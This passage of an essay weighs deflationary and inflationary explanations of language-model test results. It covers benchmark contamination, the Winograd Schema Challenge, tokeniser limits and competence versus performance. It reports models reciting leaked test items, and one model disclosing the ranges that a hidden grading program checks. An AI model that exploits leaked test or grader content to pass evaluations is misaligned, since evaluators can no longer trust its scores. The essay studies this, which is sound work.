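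The leading models may have done well because their developers kept the test out of the training data, or because they could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and a company would be unlikely to clean the data for its largest model alone.

Competitions provide fresh questions every year. In 2025 Mislav Balunović and colleagues tested models on mathematics contests as soon as the organisers released the problems. They found strong signs that models had seen a well-known American contest from 2024, but the best models also did well on harder problems from 2025. Two companies' models also reached gold-medal standard that year on new Olympiad problems.

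Old tests have become less trustworthy because models may have seen the questions in training. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched collections of web text and found 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, in one collection that developers use for training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found signs of leaks for 13.8% of a sample of MMLU questions and estimated that the leaks raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. When the researchers reworded 100 questions to refer to things indirectly, six models lost 7.0 points on average, and 19.8 points in both law and ethics. Indirect questions can be harder for anyone, so memorising may explain only part of that loss.

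Direct proof that a test leaked into training data is rare because, as Grzankowski and colleagues note, companies usually keep this data secret. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) found some. The researchers gave four Chinese base models a few solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers. One question included the original's misspelling "examble". In this way ERNIE reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, along with the official solutions.

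When the researchers gave no credit for the leaked questions they found, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points and Tencent's 1.3. These adjusted scores are rough, since a model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway, and the search missed leaks that were worded slightly differently.

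The researchers also tested finished systems on 89 programming tasks whose requirements or starting code other researchers had altered. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both kept about four fifths of their original score. Kimi also seemed to have information it shouldn't have had. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify the vocal ranges. When the researchers had Kimi list its instructions, it included the four ranges that the hidden grading program checks.

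So contamination passes Lakatos's test as an explanation. It correctly predicted that many models would do worse on fresh questions and that some could recite old ones. But if leaks explained all of a model's success, it would score no better than chance on fresh questions, and in these tests the models scored far above chance.

Some sceptics have therefore weakened the claim, saying that models do approximate retrieval, answering a new question with the stored answer to a similar one. Yetman gives the example of a translation program that uses a strict table pairing "kitten" with the French "chaton". The table has no entry for "kitty", but a looser program that compares pairs of letters finds that "kitty" is closest to "kitten" and answers "chaton". Approximate retrieval can explain some success on new questions, but the program now compares words by their stored features, which Yetman counts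 as a simple kind of representation. Sceptics who make this change give up the claim that models have no representations.

Secrecy about training data makes claims on both sides hard to refute. Mossel argues in *The Refutability Gap* that claims of reasoning in language models fail Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific claim could in principle be refuted, partly because nobody can search the data to check that a result is new. For the same reason, a sceptic's suspicion that the answer leaked into the data can't be refuted. That suspicion doesn't apply to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude and Levent Alpöge found in November 2026, because there was no earlier proof to leak.

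### The Winograd Schema Challenge

It is harder to check the claim that a test was never a real test. In the best-known case, the test's own creators made that claim.

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a replacement for the Turing test, which he considered too easy to game and too hard to score. His test used sentences like one from Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. A program sees one sentence from each pair and has to work out whom the pronoun refers to.

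The pairs keep programs from scoring well with clues that don't depend on the changed word, such as which group the sentence mentions last. Such a clue points to the same answer in both sentences, so it must be wrong for one of them. A program that relied on these clues would score 50%, while people score about 95%. The rules also excluded pairs that simple word associations could solve. For example, a sentence in which a racing car passes a school bus because "it was going so fast" is too easy, because "racing car" and "fast" often occur together.

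*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ernest Davis wrote most of the challenge's sentences, at about three pairs an hour. Six programs entered a contest in 2016, and the best scored 58% on similar pronoun problems. Researchers then gave pretrained language models some further training on such problems, and scores rose to 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November.

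Kocijan's co-authors include Gary Marcus, as well as Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had developed the test with Levesque. They concluded that the test was easy to score and natural for people but did not measure common sense. They had assumed that because people seem to use common sense to work out what "they" means, a machine would need it too, and they now call this a mistake.

They had evidence besides the disappointing winners. Simple associations solved 37 of the 273 sentences. Yanai Elazar and colleagues found that scores dropped significantly when they corrected flaws in the test and the training. Models that chose the right answer often couldn't pick out the right explanation for it.

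Some critics of the test had predicted this. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. That April the computer scientist Ed Hovy remarked that a smart graduate student could probably solve the test. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%. The test's designers admitted that they had to retreat from their earlier position.

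Kocijan and colleagues came to suspect that a model might know that big things don't fit into small containers when it resolves a pronoun, but fail to use that fact elsewhere. GPT-3's suggestion in 2020 to saw a door in half to get a table through fits this suspicion. But GPT-4's correct answers in 2023 to all fifteen of the old trick questions count somewhat against it.

They also suggested tests that might be better, such as reading a long document and answering open questions about it, or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. Chatbots and coding systems now do both every day, though they still make mistakes. A sceptic who accepted those tests in 2022 should count this as evidence for the inflationary view. Rejecting the tests now only protects the sceptical view, unless the sceptic can name a test that today's systems fail.

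### Counting the r's in "strawberry"

Defenders blamed models' trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into chunks called tokens, because the model doesn't receive individual letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the failure to a problem of perception rather than thought. An English speaker who had never learned to read might also miscount the r's while knowing what a strawberry is.

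If the explanation is right, a model should do better when it first writes the word out letter by letter, so that every letter becomes a token. DeepSeek-R1's success with "DEEPSEEK" supports this.

If the tokeniser explanation is right, a network that reads characters instead of tokens should also do better. In December 2024, researchers at Meta published such a network, the Byte Latent Transformer. On a test of spelling and small changes to words and letters, it scored about 54%, compared with about 28% for a token-based model trained on a similar amount of text. This result is the best support for the explanation because it matched a new prediction about a different kind of network.

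The third consequence, that models should have trouble with letters inside words but not with counting in general, proved false. Tairan Fu and others, whose study Grzankowski and colleagues cite for the strawberry problem, found that models could recognise the letters in a word but not count them, especially when a letter appeared more than twice. GPT-4's trouble with counting 29 letters also suggests a weakness in counting. The tokeniser therefore explains only part of the problem, and weak counting explains the rest.

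A correct count of the r's in "strawberry" is now weak evidence of understanding, because the question is famous and the answer is all over the web. A sceptic can say the defender's model memorised it. A fair test would use invented words, such as "marrorber", which has four r's.

### Bad prompts and hidden abilities

Blaming the tokeniser is one example of a more general defence, that a model has an ability but something stops it from showing. Linguists make a similar distinction between people's competence and their performance. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" but still knows how to conjugate "swim". Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence more exactly, as the capacity to meet some standard of success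 under ideal conditions. They complain that researchers apply the distinction when a model does well, suspecting a trick, but rarely when it does badly.

They list three kinds of obstacle. One is an extra demand unrelated to the ability being tested. A researcher can test grammar by asking a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English and having it answer 1 or 2, or by checking which sentence the model gives the higher probability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that checking the probabilities often gives better results than asking. A model can therefore follow a rule of grammar and still be bad at answering questions about grammar.

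Another obstacle is too little computation. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues tried the step-by-step prompt on a GPT-3 model. With the same questions and weights, its accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of arithmetic problems and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. In a more recent experiment, Jonas Geiping and colleagues could repeat a model's internal calculation as often as they liked without the model writing anything. One test sentence, from a larger set modelled on Winograd's, described someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars" as the answer, and after more it switched to "glow sticks".

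The third obstacle is interference between methods inside the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. It developed a general method for these sums, but answers it had memorised earlier interfered, so it still got new sums wrong. Its score on new sums improved when further training removed the memorised answers. The researchers could detect the general method before the scores improved.

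The excuse that the prompt was bad is easier to abuse. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% whatever the wording. On 100 questions, chance typically moves the score by about 5 points either way, and the best of 20 wordings will score about 59% on average. So researchers have to choose the wording on one set of questions and measure the improvement on another. A prompt can also give away the answer. Telling a model that Sam can see the popcorn through the transparent bag, for example, supplies the inference the story was meant to test.

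Still, this defence led to a successful prediction. If models failed because they answered too quickly, training them to write out long working should improve their answers without any special phrase in the prompt. Reasoning models did improve in this way, most clearly on the ciphers and renamed planning problems that earlier models had failed.

### Comparing models with people

Defenders also say, often without testing any people, that people make the same mistakes. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that researchers tend to judge machines against an inflated picture of human ability, a bias he calls anthropofabulation. Millière makes a similar point about grammar in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024). Linguists often ignore people's slips when they judge what people know, so it isn't obvious that they should count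 a model's slips against it.

Test conditions can also favour one side. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in deeply nested sentences. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had been given no examples. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

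Firestone proposes three ways to make such comparisons fair: give machines human limits, give people machine limits, or adapt the task to each. For example, an image-recognition network that had to choose from a fixed list of labels gave a pattern of stripes and swirls the seemingly absurd label "crossword puzzle". When people were given the same kind of limit and had to choose from a list too, they agreed with the network's labels more often than expected by chance.

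Testing under fair conditions can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, but their vocal tract might be the reason, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, a failure his vocal tract couldn't explain. Firestone reports a similar result for some image-recognition networks, which did little better than chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly better than chance after a million.

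Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama trained on over ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments, predicts human choices well. But Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues found in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) that other language models, given only information about the task, matched people about as closely on one standard experiment. They conclude that matching human behaviour is poor evidence that a model works as people do.

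A model doesn't need humanlike mechanisms to have an ability, and Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that it does mechanistic chauvinism. A network that adds by a reliable general method can add, even if no person adds that way, whereas one that only looks up stored sums can't. Da Pelo and colleagues offer the comparison of an aeroplane, which flies but explains little about birds because it flies differently.

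### When an explanation stops predicting anything

The main objection to the competence defence is that it can become impossible to refute. "Ideal conditions" can mean almost anything, so a defender can answer every failure by imagining better conditions. Millière and Rathkopf partly answer this by requiring that the extra demand blamed for a failure be conceptually independent of the ability and make performance worse. This test works well for grammar, because answering "1" or "2" isn't part of grammar, but other cases are harder to settle.

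Taylor Webb and colleagues showed that models could solve puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave models similar puzzles with a scrambled alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb's group replied that these puzzles require counting positions, which models do badly unless they can use a program. A sceptic can answer that keeping track of steps through an unfamiliar order is a large part of what the puzzles test. Each side can keep its view until they agree on which skills count as part of reasoning by analogy.

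Nim's case suggests that a defender could list the possible obstacles in advance, remove them, and agree to give up the claim if the model still fails on new questions. The obstacles might be unfamiliar instructions, too little step-by-step working or letters the model can't see. Researchers can also look for the obstacle inside the network and remove it, as Beckmann and colleagues did with interference in the taxi model. Their repair fixed some of the failures on the hardest detours, but most remained.

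Among the deflationary explanations, contamination has the best record. The objection that ChatGPT isn't a pure language model also implies something testable, that base models will fail where chatbots succeed. This was right about ARC puzzles but wrong about simple sums. The claim that a model adds without understanding addition is degenerating by Lakatos's rule, unless the sceptic can name something else the model should get wrong as a result.

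Two of the inflationary explanations, the tokeniser and the need for more working, predicted results that nobody had yet seen. "People fail too" held up on the altered belief stories, but it has no support on the many tests that people haven't taken. If a defender can't name what is hiding an ability, the claim that the ability is there is as empty as the sceptic's claim about addition. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that crediting a model with an ability normally predicts something, since a model that can keep track of other people's beliefs should succeed at other tasks that need the same skill. A defender who explains away every failure on those tasks is no longer making that prediction.
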